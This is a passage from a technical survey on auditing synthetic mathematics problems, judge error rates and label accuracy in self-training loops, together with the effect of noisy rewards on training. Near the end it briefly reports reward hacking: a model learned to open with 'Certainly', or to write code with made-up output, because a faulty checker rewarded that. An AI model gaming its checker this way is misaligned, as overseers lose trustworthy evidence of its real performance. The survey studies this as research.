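A false-alarm rate measured on human-written problems may be wrong for generated ones, most obviously because the two sets may differ in difficulty. The *FLAMES* filter rejected 80,000 of the 150,000 synthetic problems, or 53%. With the average false-alarm rate from MATH-500 and an assumed sensitivity of 90%, the corrected flaw rate is 39%. If the synthetic problems were as hard for the filter as the level 5 problems in MATH-500, the false-alarm rate would be 49% and the corrected flaw rate only 10%. If they were as easy as the level 1 problems, the corrected flaw rate would be 52%. Half of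 the synthetic problems came from grade-school seeds and half from competition seeds, and the generator had made all of them more complex, so no single level is clearly the right match.

MATH has been public since 2021, and a judge that saw its problems during training may recognize them as legitimate. The false-alarm rate would then be higher on new problems than in the test. Generated problems can also have odd wording or unrealistic stories, which some judges mistake for mathematical flaws.

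Sensitivity has the same weakness. A model prompted to delete a premise or add a conflict often produces an obvious flaw, while a questioner trained against a solver may produce subtle ones. An auditor who assumes 90% sensitivity when the true figure is 60% will underestimate the flaw rate. In the example with 45% flagged, the auditor would estimate a flaw rate of 25%, but using the true sensitivity would give 50%.

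### Blind spots that judges share

A judge is most likely to miss a flaw when it makes the same mistake as the generator. For example, a generator may write a problem whose side lengths rule out the stated 30° angle, and a judge that also fails to calculate the angle will miss the contradiction. Using a judge from the same model family as the generator increases this risk, and measuring the judge's sensitivity on another generator's questions won't reveal the increase.

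Adding a second judge helps less than you would expect from the individual error rates. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 137 of the 848 flawed questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 166. If their mistakes were independent, both would have accepted about 27 of the same questions (848 × 137/848 × 166/848), but they shared 95. All five models in the largest group accepted the same 54. Some of these questions may be valid ones that the experts mislabeled, but many are probably flawed in ways that current training makes models overlook.

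Mixing model families may reduce shared errors. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models vote on the correct outputs for 500 programming tasks whose answers were already known. A vote among four solutions from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right output 89.9% of the time, while a vote among two from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3-235B gave it 92.6%, cutting the error rate by about a quarter. The comparison doesn't include four solutions from Qwen3-235B alone, so part of the gain could come from Qwen3 being the better programmer.

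### Why a strong solver's failure is weak evidence

Some pipelines skip the judge and discard any problem that a strong model can't solve. Wu and colleagues removed about 36.9% of their generated programming tasks because GPT-5 passed none of the tests, reasoning that such tasks were probably ambiguous or incomplete. But the tests came from model votes, and a correct program fails if the expected outputs are wrong. When people checked 150 tasks from the training set, 90.0% were well defined and 87.3% had correct test outputs. Nearly all the wrong outputs came from a formatting fault that left the expected output empty, so no program could pass those tests, even if the task was clear.

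Models can also fail a problem because it is too hard. *Soohak*'s most difficult set has 340 problems, including 124 that none of the models Son and colleagues evaluated solved. An outside organization examined a random sample of the whole collection and raised possible issues with about 5% of the sample. If 5% of the 340 problems (17) were flawed, at least 107 of the 124 unsolved problems would be sound. The flaw rate could be higher among the hardest problems, but it would have to be more than three times as high for flaws to explain most of the unsolved ones.

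The value of a failure as evidence depends on how often the solver fails on sound problems. Suppose 20% of a pool is flawed and the solver fails on 95% of the flawed problems. If it also fails on 40% of the sound ones, the probability that a failed problem is flawed is

0.20 × 0.95/(0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 0.37

If it fails on only 2% of the sound ones, the probability is 92%. Discarding failures is therefore reasonable in a pool of easy problems, but in a pool of hard ones it mostly removes sound problems.

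### Combining a judge with human checks

An auditor can avoid borrowed error rates by having the judge label the whole pool and people check a random subset of it. The human checks show how far the judge's flagged rate is from the truth in this pool. Let J be the share that the judge flags in the whole pool, j the share it flags in the subset, and h the share of the subset that people find flawed. The corrected estimate is

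J + (h − j)

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, as long as the subset is random and the human labels are correct.

Suppose a judge flags 3,600 of 8,000 questions, so J = 45%. People check 200 questions without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find flawed | 43 | 5 | 48 |
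| People find sound | 43 | 109 | 152 |
| Total | 86 | 114 | 200 |

Here j = 86/200 = 43% and h = 48/200 = 24%, so the estimate is 45% + (24% − 43%) = 26%, with a margin of error of about 6.3 points. The human checks alone would give 24% with a margin of 5.9 points. Adding this judge makes the estimate less precise because its frequent disagreements with people add more noise than its labels remove.

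Giving the judge less weight solves this problem. The improved estimate is

h + w(J − j)

where w is the flaw rate among flagged questions minus the flaw rate among cleared ones. In the example, w = 43/86 − 5/114, or about 0.46. The estimate becomes 24.9%, with a margin of 5.0 points. People would have to check about 280 questions to reach that precision alone, so the judge has saved 80 checks. A judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would save far more. With a quarter of the pool flawed, 200 human checks combined with its labels would be worth about 840 on their own.

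The subset also gives the judge's error rates for this pool. The judge caught 43 of 48 flawed questions, or 90%, with a Wilson interval of 78% to 95%, and rejected 43 of 152 sound ones, or 28%. As in any hand audit, the estimate becomes a range when people can't decide whether some questions are flawed.

People need to check questions that the judge cleared as well as those it flagged. The annotators of FaultyMath reviewed only problems that GPT-4 had judged unsolvable, which revealed its false alarms but not the flaws it had missed. In the example above, 5 of the 114 cleared questions were flawed. At that rate, about 190 of the 4,400 cleared questions in the whole pool would be flawed, and an audit of only the flagged questions would miss them all.

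## What audits of self-training loops have found, round by round

Four research groups have checked the output of a self-training loop after successive rounds, and all four found that its labels became less accurate. They worked with open models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Only one group had people check every answer, and the others relied on a stronger model.

Huang and colleagues studied R-Zero, as did Li and colleagues. *Learning What to Practice* describes DiagEvo, a loop that records the solver's recurring mistakes and prompts the questioner to write problems that target them. In *AERO*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited a loop in which a single model writes mathematics and physics problems, solves them and checks the solutions.

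| Loop | Model | Questions per round | Pool | Judge | Measure | First and last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | Filtered | GPT-4o | Correct labels | 79% in round 1, 63% in round 3 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Probably 500 | Not stated | Gemini | Correct labels | 71.0% in round 1, 42.2% in round 4 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | Raw | GPT-5.6-Sol | Valid questions | 76.5% in round 1, 49.0% in round 10 |
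| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 97 in round 10 | Raw, valid questions only | GPT-5.6-Sol | Correct majority answers | 2.06% in round 10 |
| DiagEvo without its safeguards | Qwen3-8B-Base | 200 | Not stated | Qwen3.8-Max, then people | Correct labels | 83% in round 1, 65% in round 5 |
| AERO, majority vote | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not stated | Not stated | DeepSeek-R1 | Correct majority answers | 70.00% in round 1, 35.06% in round 5 |
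| AERO, its own labels | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not stated | Not stated | DeepSeek-R1 | Correct labels | 72.27% in round 1, 50.91% in round 5 |

The trend is the same in every row, but the percentages are not comparable across rows because the groups sampled different pools and counted different things.

### R-Zero's labels over four rounds

In the first audit by Huang and colleagues, the pseudo-labels matched GPT-4o's answers on 158 of 200 filtered questions (79%) in round one, 138 (69%) in round two and 126 (63%) in round three. Newcombe's method gives an interval of 7 to 25 points for the fall from round one to round three, so sampling error is a very unlikely explanation. The interval for the change from round two to round three runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 3, so on this evidence alone the decline could have stopped after round two.

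A larger audit in the same paper, with Gemini as the judge, suggests that it continued. The sample size given in the text is 500 questions, and every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 per round.

| Round | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion, one model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 53.4% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 46.6% |
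| 3 | 50.8% | 52.2% | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 44.0% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 33.8% |

With samples of 500, the fall from 56.2% to 48.8% has a confidence interval of 1 to 14 points. The declines were similar across the three model sizes, at 24 to 29 points over four rounds. But each questioner targets problems on which its own solver's answers disagree, so similar declines don't mean the three sizes faced equally hard questions.

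The decline is more worrying because the consistency filter used the same band of vote shares in every round. The retained labels therefore had broadly similar vote support in rounds one and three, but fewer were correct in round three. Agreement had become a poorer guide to correctness, and a developer who monitored only vote shares would probably have missed the decline.

### Ten rounds and a usable share of 1%

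In the ten-round R-Zero run by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol judged 76.5% of the sampled raw questions valid in round one, 39.5% in round five and 49.0% in round ten. The increase after round five may not be real, since its interval runs from just below zero to 19 percentage points.

An auditor who tracked only validity might have thought the worst was over and missed the fall in the accuracy of R-Zero's labels, which are its solver's majority answers. In round one, R-Zero's labels for valid questions were about as accurate as those of R-Quest, the loop whose solver learns to reject invalid questions. By round ten, only 2.06% of R-Zero's were right. The only counts that fit this percentage are 2 right answers out of 97, so GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently verified a reference answer for all but one of the 98 valid questions.

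A question is usable for training if it is valid and its label is right. In terms of the validity rate v and the label-error share e, the usable share is

v(1 − e) = 0.49 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.01

About 1% of the raw pool was usable, so of the 10,000 candidate questions in a round, about 100 would be valid and have the right answer attached. R-Quest's usable share in the same round was about 52%.

The Wilson interval for 2 usable questions in 200 is 0.3% to 3.6%, but it probably understates the uncertainty because the questions from R-Zero's questioner become more repetitive over time. When GPT-5.6-Sol grouped the training questions by mathematical task, the five largest groups held 17.0% of them in round one and 69.0% in round five. If that trend continued, the 97 questions in round ten may cover only a few distinct tasks, and a solver that misunderstands one task will get every version of it wrong.

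The strict scoring also counted missing answers as wrong, although a question without an extracted answer may never reach training. The figure describes the pool before filtering. Even if the filter had discarded half the pool and kept every usable question, only 2% of the training set would have been usable. In round five, the filter had lowered the share of valid questions. These corrections are unlikely to change the conclusion that nearly all the labels were bad by round ten.

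### DiagEvo and AERO

DiagEvo tested its solver on 200 generated questions after each round of training. The solver answered each question 12 times, and its most frequent answer became the label. Qwen3.8-Max proposed reference answers by majority vote over 16 attempts, and people checked them all and corrected the mistakes. When the loop ran without its record of past mistakes and with only an ordinary consistency filter, label accuracy fell from 83% in round one to 65% in round five, a drop of 18 points (interval 9 to 26).

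Two other versions of the solver answered the same round-five questions. One trained with the record of mistakes and scored 72%. The other trained with both that record and a stricter filter, which requires the leading answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up, and scored 75%.

Since all three versions answered the same questions, they should be compared by counting how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The gain from 72% to 75% is a net change of six questions, which would be significant at the 5% level in an exact test only if six questions improved and none got worse. The total gain from 65% to 75% is a net change of 20 questions, which would be significant even if 80 of the 200 answers had changed in one direction or the other. Neither calculation accounts for chance differences between training runs.

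AERO's figures fell further. Gao and colleagues found that the solver's majority answers matched DeepSeek-R1's 70.00% of the time in round one, 62.32% in round two, 44.53% in round three, 43.28% in round four and 35.06% in round five. However, AERO does not train on majority answers. For each problem, it takes the two most common answers and asks the model to solve the problem again twice, once assuming the first answer is wrong and once assuming the second is. It keeps the problem only if both new attempts reach the same result, which becomes the label.

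These labels matched DeepSeek-R1's answers 72.27% of the time in round one, 74.97% in round two and 50.91% in round five. By this measure, about half of the labels AERO produced for training in round five were right, while a majority vote would have been right on about a third. Some of that advantage may come from selection, because AERO discards problems on which the two new attempts disagree, and those are probably harder than average. Gao and colleagues don't state whether both accuracy figures cover the same problems. They also give no sample size, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for either figure.

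### How much depends on the judge

For R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model, the GPT-4o figures are 8 points higher than the Gemini figures in round one, 13 points higher in round two and 14 points higher in round three. The samples are too small to show that the gap grew, but sampling error alone would not normally produce a gap this large. GPT-4o may have shared more of the solver's mistakes, or Gemini may have made more mistakes of its own.

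Comparing these results with Li and colleagues' validity figures suggests that GPT-4o accepted too many labels as correct. R-Quest's training data drew equally on the filtered pools of R-Zero's first five rounds, and only 41% of those questions were valid. In round five, about 28% of the filtered questions were valid. Even if round four had contributed no valid questions, the first three rounds could have averaged no more than about 59%. A label cannot be right if the question has no answer, yet GPT-4o accepted an average of 70% of the labels in those three rounds.

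The likely explanation is that GPT-4o often answered invalid questions and made the same unstated assumptions as the solver, because a judge asked only for an answer will usually supply one. The comparison does not prove this, since the two runs used slightly different settings and removing duplicates changes the mix of questions.

DiagEvo's human-checked result raises a similar problem. In round five, 65% of the labels in its unprotected version were correct, while only 39.5% of R-Zero's raw questions were valid. Both figures can be accurate if DiagEvo's questioner, which had twice as many parameters and a somewhat different training schedule, wrote a larger share of valid questions. But the human checkers started from answers proposed by Qwen3.8-Max, and the published procedure assigns an answer to all 200 questions, with no category for questions without one. Some invalid questions could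 therefore have been counted as correct. Applying a validity rubric to those 200 questions, with the proposed answers hidden, would show how much of the difference is real.

A judge's accuracy can also change from round to round. Suppose 70% of a loop's labels are right in every round, but the judge answers 95% of the questions correctly in round one and only 75% in round five, because the questions have become harder. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the solver's and never match a wrong label, measured accuracy falls from 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% to 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, a drop of 14 points even though the labels are no worse. This could account for part of AERO's decline, since DeepSeek-R1 had to answer the harder problems too. Mistakes shared by the judge and the solver have the opposite effect and hide a real decline.

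### Labels that improved

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that label accuracy rose over three rounds of self-training. Its method, EasyRL, trains models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 20,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, an existing collection with known answers. The model first trains on 2,000 of the easier problems with their real answers. It then labels the remaining 18,000 harder problems and trains on the labels that seem most reliable. Yu and colleagues withheld the real answers to these 18,000 from training and used them to measure the labels' accuracy.

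EasyRL has no questioner and used the same 18,000 problems in every round, so the measured accuracy could change only if the solver's answers did. In R-Zero, DiagEvo and AERO, the questions also change, and the reward or training data push the questioner toward problems on which the solver's answers disagree. A steadily improving solver can therefore still produce worse labels if the questions get harder.

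EasyRL also had more safeguards against wrong labels. The 2,000 correctly labeled problems stayed in the training data in every round, and the remaining problems entered gradually. The model answered each problem twice and accepted the label at once if both answers agreed. It reconsidered problems with moderate disagreement and left the most uncertain ones for a later round. The rising accuracy is evidence that self-training can improve a solver when the questions are fixed and some answers are known, but it doesn't show that pseudo-labels would have improved in a loop where the model writes its own questions.

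Even within EasyRL, the trend depends on which problems are measured. Later rounds drew on problems that earlier rounds had left unresolved, and these were harder. On a difficulty scale from 1 to 10, the full set of 18,000 problems averaged 6.93, while the problems selected in round three averaged 7.03 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7.43 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the selected problems could therefore fall while accuracy on the full set rises. Auditors should use the full set, which stays fixed across rounds, to check whether the solver is improving, and the selected problems to check what it is learning from.

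### Harder questions, invalid questions or a worse solver

Falling label accuracy can have several causes, which call for different responses. If valid questions are becoming harder, the loop may be working as intended and need only better labels. If more questions are invalid, the problem is in the questioner. If the solver is getting worse, the loop is damaging the model it is supposed to improve.

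An auditor can separate these causes by saving the solver and questions from an early round and a late round, removing the invalid questions, and having both solvers answer both sets. Each cause on its own would produce a different pattern of results.

| Cause | Validity rate | Early solver on late valid questions, compared with early ones | Late solver on early valid questions, compared with early solver |
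|---|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Unchanged | Less accurate | No worse |
| More invalid questions | Lower | Unchanged | No worse |
| Worse solver | Unchanged | Unchanged | Less accurate |

Huang and colleagues used a design close to this one. They gave each of their three question sets to the base model and to the solver from each round, and scored the answers against GPT-4o's.

| Model | Round 1 questions | Round 2 questions | Round 3 questions |
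|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.0% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| Solver after round 1 | 59.0% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| Solver after round 2 | 57.0% | 51.5% | 45.0% |
| Solver after round 3 | 61.0% | 53.5% | 50.5% |

The round-three solver did at least as well as the round-one solver on every set, so a worse solver does not explain why the labels got worse over these rounds. Huang and colleagues conclude that the questions became harder, citing the round-one solver's fall from 59.0% to 47.0%. But that solver had trained on questions from the round-one pool, which gave it an advantage on the first set. The base model had trained on none of the three sets, and its scores show no clear trend, since the difference between 48.0% and 44.0% is well within sampling error.

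The sets also included invalid questions, which lower a solver's score much as hard ones do. Li and colleagues found that the share of valid questions roughly halved over five rounds of R-Zero, so invalid questions probably explain a good part of the early decline. It is still unclear how much harder the valid questions became.

Invalid questions cannot explain the result in round ten, because the 2.06% covers only valid ones. By then R-Zero's solver scored well below the base model on mathematics benchmarks, so it had almost certainly become worse. But it still solved about a third of the benchmark problems, which suggests that the questioner had also settled on tasks the solver was particularly bad at. Li and colleagues did not publish the early solver's accuracy on the round-ten questions, which would show how much each factor contributed.

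Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in AERO's label accuracy to harder problems. The solver probably did not get worse, because its benchmark scores generally rose as label accuracy fell. But they did not measure validity or test a fixed solver on each round's problems, so they cannot rule out that a growing share of invalid problems caused the decline.

DiagEvo used a fixed solver, the untrained Qwen3-8B-Base, and found that its error rate rose over the rounds, both with and without the record of mistakes. Without the record, the average question also grew from 45.6 words to 168.9. Longer questions can require more reasoning, but they also have more room for conflicting conditions, and the error rate doesn't distinguish between the two. With the record, questions stayed at about 73 words after round two and the error rate still rose, so length alone cannot explain the increase.

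Harder tasks can lower label accuracy even when every task has an answer. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes loops that add larger instances each round, on tasks such as grid navigation and Bash commands. A program can test the labels for these tasks. Labels taken directly from the model's answers to the Bash tasks fell from 7.9% correct in round one to 0.5% in round three, while labels assembled from smaller pieces fell from 90.6% to 80.6%. In grid navigation, assembled labels were still 93.8% correct after 12 rounds, down from 99.1%. These results show that the way a loop produces its labels can matter much more than the number of rounds, although the tasks were not generated mathematics questions.

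The full comparison of early and late solvers would add little computation to an audit. If two solvers each answer 200 early and 200 late questions ten times, they produce 8,000 responses, while R-Zero's solver produces 80,000 each round just to label and filter candidate questions. Most of the work would be deciding which of the 400 questions are valid and finding their correct answers.

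## How much flawed data training can tolerate

A solver can keep improving even when much of its problem pool is flawed. In round ten of R-Quest, GPT-5.6-Sol judged about half of the raw pool to be flawed, yet Li and colleagues recorded the solver's best mathematics score of the run. In the same round, nearly all of R-Zero's raw pool was flawed, and its solver scored 11.57 points below the untrained model. The kind of flaw matters as well as the number of flawed problems, because a wrong reference answer changes the model only when some of the model's attempts match that answer.

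### What a wrong label does to one update

Suppose a solver attempts a problem eight times. Three attempts give the right answer, four make the same habitual mistake, and one gives a different wrong answer. The table shows the GRPO advantages for three possible reference answers.

| Reference answer | Right answer (3 attempts) | Habitual mistake (4 attempts) | Other wrong answer (1 attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|
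| The right answer | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| The habitual mistake | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| A number that no attempt gave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a problem's label is a mistake the model habitually makes, training makes that mistake more likely and the right answer less likely. An arbitrary wrong label usually just wastes the eight attempts at the problem, because none of them matches it. If the model gives that answer once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight has a 0.8% chance of containing a match. For a mistake the model makes 30% of the time, the chance is 94%.

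Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems after replacing between 10% and 90% of the correct labels. The inactive labels were strings the model was very unlikely to write. The active ones were wrong answers taken from the model's own attempts during training. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8 on six mathematics benchmarks.

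| Share of labels that are wrong | Average score, inactive labels | Average score, active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% inactive labels, only 80 problems had a correct answer, and the model still gained more than 11 points. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only eight problems, and its MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points before the training reward leveled off. With 90% active labels, the model ended up worse than it began. Between 30% and 70%, results for the two kinds of label differ by less than two points, which could be chance. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, however, scores were about eight points lower with active labels than with inactive ones at both 50% and 70%.

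Active labels do less damage than the table of advantages might suggest, because updates on one problem also affect others. Early in training, the model's accuracy rose on mislabeled problems almost as fast as on correctly labeled ones, and only later did it fall behind. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple balance. Let e be the share of wrong labels, and let G₁ and G₂ be the average size of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labeled problems. Let γ measure how much an update on a correctly labeled problem helps with a mislabeled one. Right answers gain ground on mislabeled problems as long as

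γ(1 − e)G₁ > e·G₂

or, equivalently, as long as e is below γG₁/(γG₁ + G₂). If γ is 0.5 and the advantages are equally large, the limit is one third. If the wrong labels rarely match anything, so that G₂ is a tenth of G₁, the limit rises to 83%.

The proof assumes that the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong label. Wrong pseudo-labels are the solver's most frequent answers, so they usually break this assumption and are nearly always active. Pseudo-labels on invalid questions are active for the same reason.

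### The dispute over wrong and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that models gained up to 24 points on MATH-500 when every label was supposedly wrong, and finished within 5 points of the same models trained on right answers. They also reported gains from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes one version of that test, in which a coin flip decides whether an attempt earns a reward.

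Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gains from random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggested that training brings out reasoning patterns the model had already learned. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) attributes the gains to a bias in GRPO's clipping, which limits how far an update can move the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to data contamination, meaning benchmark questions had leaked into the model's earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the rewards activate memorized answers. Under any of these explanations, a higher benchmark score is not evidence that the model learned mathematics from the rewards.

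Zhu and Kang found in an audit that about 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were right, and offered this as a different explanation for the wrong-label result. It can't explain the gains from coin flips, which involve no labels. They removed the problems with right labels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest using GRPO, with 16 attempts per problem. For comparison, they trained the same model on right labels, on random integers from 1 to 1,000, and with a format reward for any attempt that put its answer in a box. Two of the test sets, AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, came out after the last update to the model's weights, so the model could not have memorized them.

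Training on entirely wrong labels gave scores 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than training on correct labels. The wrong labels did no better than the format reward, which suggests that they taught the model little beyond how to present an answer. Random integers were far worse, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its scores before training.

The collapse under random integers is compatible with the mild effect of inactive labels in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because that experiment always left some right labels in place and its wrong labels were strings that the model would almost never write. A random integer, however, sometimes matches one of the model's guesses. In a group of 16, a lone match gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, and with no right labels in the pool, the model can learn only from these accidental matches.

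Zhu and Kang also mixed right and wrong labels. Compared with clean data, accuracy was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points lower with 100%, and it fell steadily in between. They conclude that no level of noise is safe. But a 1.5-point loss could be chance on benchmarks this small (each year's AIME has only 30 problems), so the main evidence for harm at low rates is the steady trend.

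These wrong labels were active because Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had generated them. The model received 149% more reward on them than on right labels, since it only had to repeat its own mistakes. A developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the run was going unusually well. But the model's answers to AIME problems shrank from an average of 1,343 tokens to 932, and when allowed several attempts per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

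#### Algorithms that were meant to help

Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO designed to reduce bias or stabilize training, including Dr. GRPO, on data with half the labels wrong. None was clearly better than ordinary GRPO on the same data, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO on clean data. One variant, PGFC, corrects the rewards using an estimate of the noise rate. It failed even though they gave it the true rate. PGFC assumes that errors are random and independent, but a wrong label causes every right answer to its problem to be marked wrong.

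Changing the labels worked better in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Their method replaces a label when the model settles on a different answer more and more consistently during training. When half the labels were wrong and active, the method raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9.

Zhu and Kang's last experiment is among the few on large models. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or corrected versions of the 600 database-query examples from their audit. Errors affected 62% of the originals, and models trained on them scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected versions. Label errors can therefore harm large models too, although these errors were made by people and the task involved database queries rather than mathematics.

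#### Experiments that found more tolerance

Rahman and colleagues replaced right answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer, a label that rewards the model's errors about as often as any wrong label could. They used 2,048 problems and several Qwen and Llama models. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models scored close to their clean-data results. Qwen models trained on mathematics kept their gains at 70%, while Llama models began to deteriorate at 50%. On mathematics, the Llama model's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, so it was apparently learning wrong answers as easily as right ones.

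Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, corrupted the rewards used to train Qwen3 8B on a programming task. Validation scores stayed within one point of the result with clean rewards at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. They warn that these figures don't establish a general tolerance threshold. The noise was random, so the model couldn't learn a particular wrong answer from it.

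Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Zhu and Kang measured how much worse models did than with clean data, while the claim that Qwen models "keep their gains" is based on a comparison with the untrained model. A model that gains 25 points with flawed data instead of 30 with clean data fits both descriptions. The choice of problems matters too. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so it could solve every problem at least some of the time, which isn't guaranteed in a self-training loop.

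### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a mathematical condition for the two outcomes. It depends on the factor J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where, as before, ρ⁺ is the rate of false acceptances and ρ⁻ the rate of false rejections. For a single problem, let p be the probability that the model's answer is wrong. In GRPO, the expected advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Applying that difference to the model's probabilities gives

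dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is positive, p falls toward 0 and the model learns.
- If J is zero, the rewards carry no information and p only drifts.
- If J is negative, p rises toward 1 and the model unlearns what it knew.

If ρ⁺ is 0.3 and ρ⁻ is 0.2, J is 0.5. According to the paper, learning then takes roughly twice as many steps as with perfect rewards but eventually reaches the same accuracy. This implies that a developer can make up for noise with more computation.

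Rad and colleagues tested the condition by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks and flipping rewards at random. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training runs are finite, so slower learning can still produce a worse final model. According to *Checking the Checkers*, clean rewards in these experiments gave a score of 20.8. At J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, so J alone did not determine the result.

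#### Where label errors break the assumptions

The theory assumes that a checker treats all wrong answers alike. But a checker with a wrong label accepts one particular wrong answer and no right ones, so J is −ρ⁺ on that problem, however few labels in the pool are wrong. More training on that problem alone would make the model more likely to give that wrong answer.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows how much the pattern of errors can matter. Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker with deliberately introduced errors. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% delayed learning but barely changed the final result. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word, still did most of the arithmetic correctly, and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model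 wrote code with made-up output instead of calculating, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. Wrong labels could have a similar effect if many shared one mistake, such as leaving out negative solutions, because the model could then learn the mistake as a general rule.

The equation also treats each problem in isolation, so it underestimates how well a model can learn from a mix of sound and flawed problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed every reward on 40% of the questions, so that J was −1 for those questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without reversals. It learned nothing when rewards were reversed on 50% of the questions.

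Averaging J over the whole pool gives a rough way to understand this result. If a share e of the labels is wrong and a share a of the model's wrong answers matches them, the average is

(1 − e) − e·a

which is zero when e = 1/(1 + a). Reversed rewards accept every wrong answer, so a = 1 and the limit is 50%, as in the experiment. If only 30% of wrong answers match, the limit is 77%. The average is not a reliable threshold, however, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the questions reversed, when the average J was still 0.4.

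Error rates also change during training. As the model learns a mistake, more of its wrong answers match the label and J becomes more negative. Rad and colleagues allow for this, but their equation then gives only the direction of learning at each moment. Finally, an invalid question has no right answer, so ρ⁻ and J are undefined for it.

### The matched repair experiment

The most direct evidence on invalid questions comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets shared 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 (40%) were invalid in the first set. For the second set, GPT-5.6-Sol repaired those questions, keeping the subject and changing the difficulty as little as possible.

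The two models performed similarly at first and then diverged. Their final averages over seven mathematics benchmarks were 46.54 with the invalid questions and 49.91 with the repaired ones. The untrained model scores 46.17, so training on the invalid questions gained only 0.37 points, compared with 3.74 for the repaired ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that invalid questions contribute to the solver's decline. But their experiment had only two arms, and neither removed the 507 invalid questions without replacing them. The 3.37-point gap therefore combines any harm from the invalid questions with any benefit from 507 additional good ones. Training on the 766 valid questions alone would separate the two effects.

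| Score with the 766 valid questions alone | What the gap would mean |
|---|---|
| About 49.9 | The invalid questions did all the damage, and the repaired ones added nothing |
| About 48.2 | Harm and added benefit contributed equally |
| About 46.5 | The invalid questions were harmless, and the repaired ones provided the whole gain |

If invalid questions harm the model, a developer should delete them even when repairing them is too expensive. If they are merely useless, deleting them saves computation but won't improve the model.

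Results from other experiments conflict. The eight-problem result suggests that 766 good questions might be enough, in which case most of the gap would be due to harm from the flawed data. In the *FLAMES* experiment, however, filtering out about half the problems lowered scores slightly, although the filter also discarded many sound ones. A third arm would settle the question for this model, preferably with the same number of training steps and with repeated runs. Li and colleagues report only one final score per set, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the gap.

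### How errors compound over rounds

Most of these experiments train a model once on a fixed set of labels. In a self-training loop, mistakes from one round affect the labels used in the next. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues call the resulting breakdown an "error avalanche" in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025).

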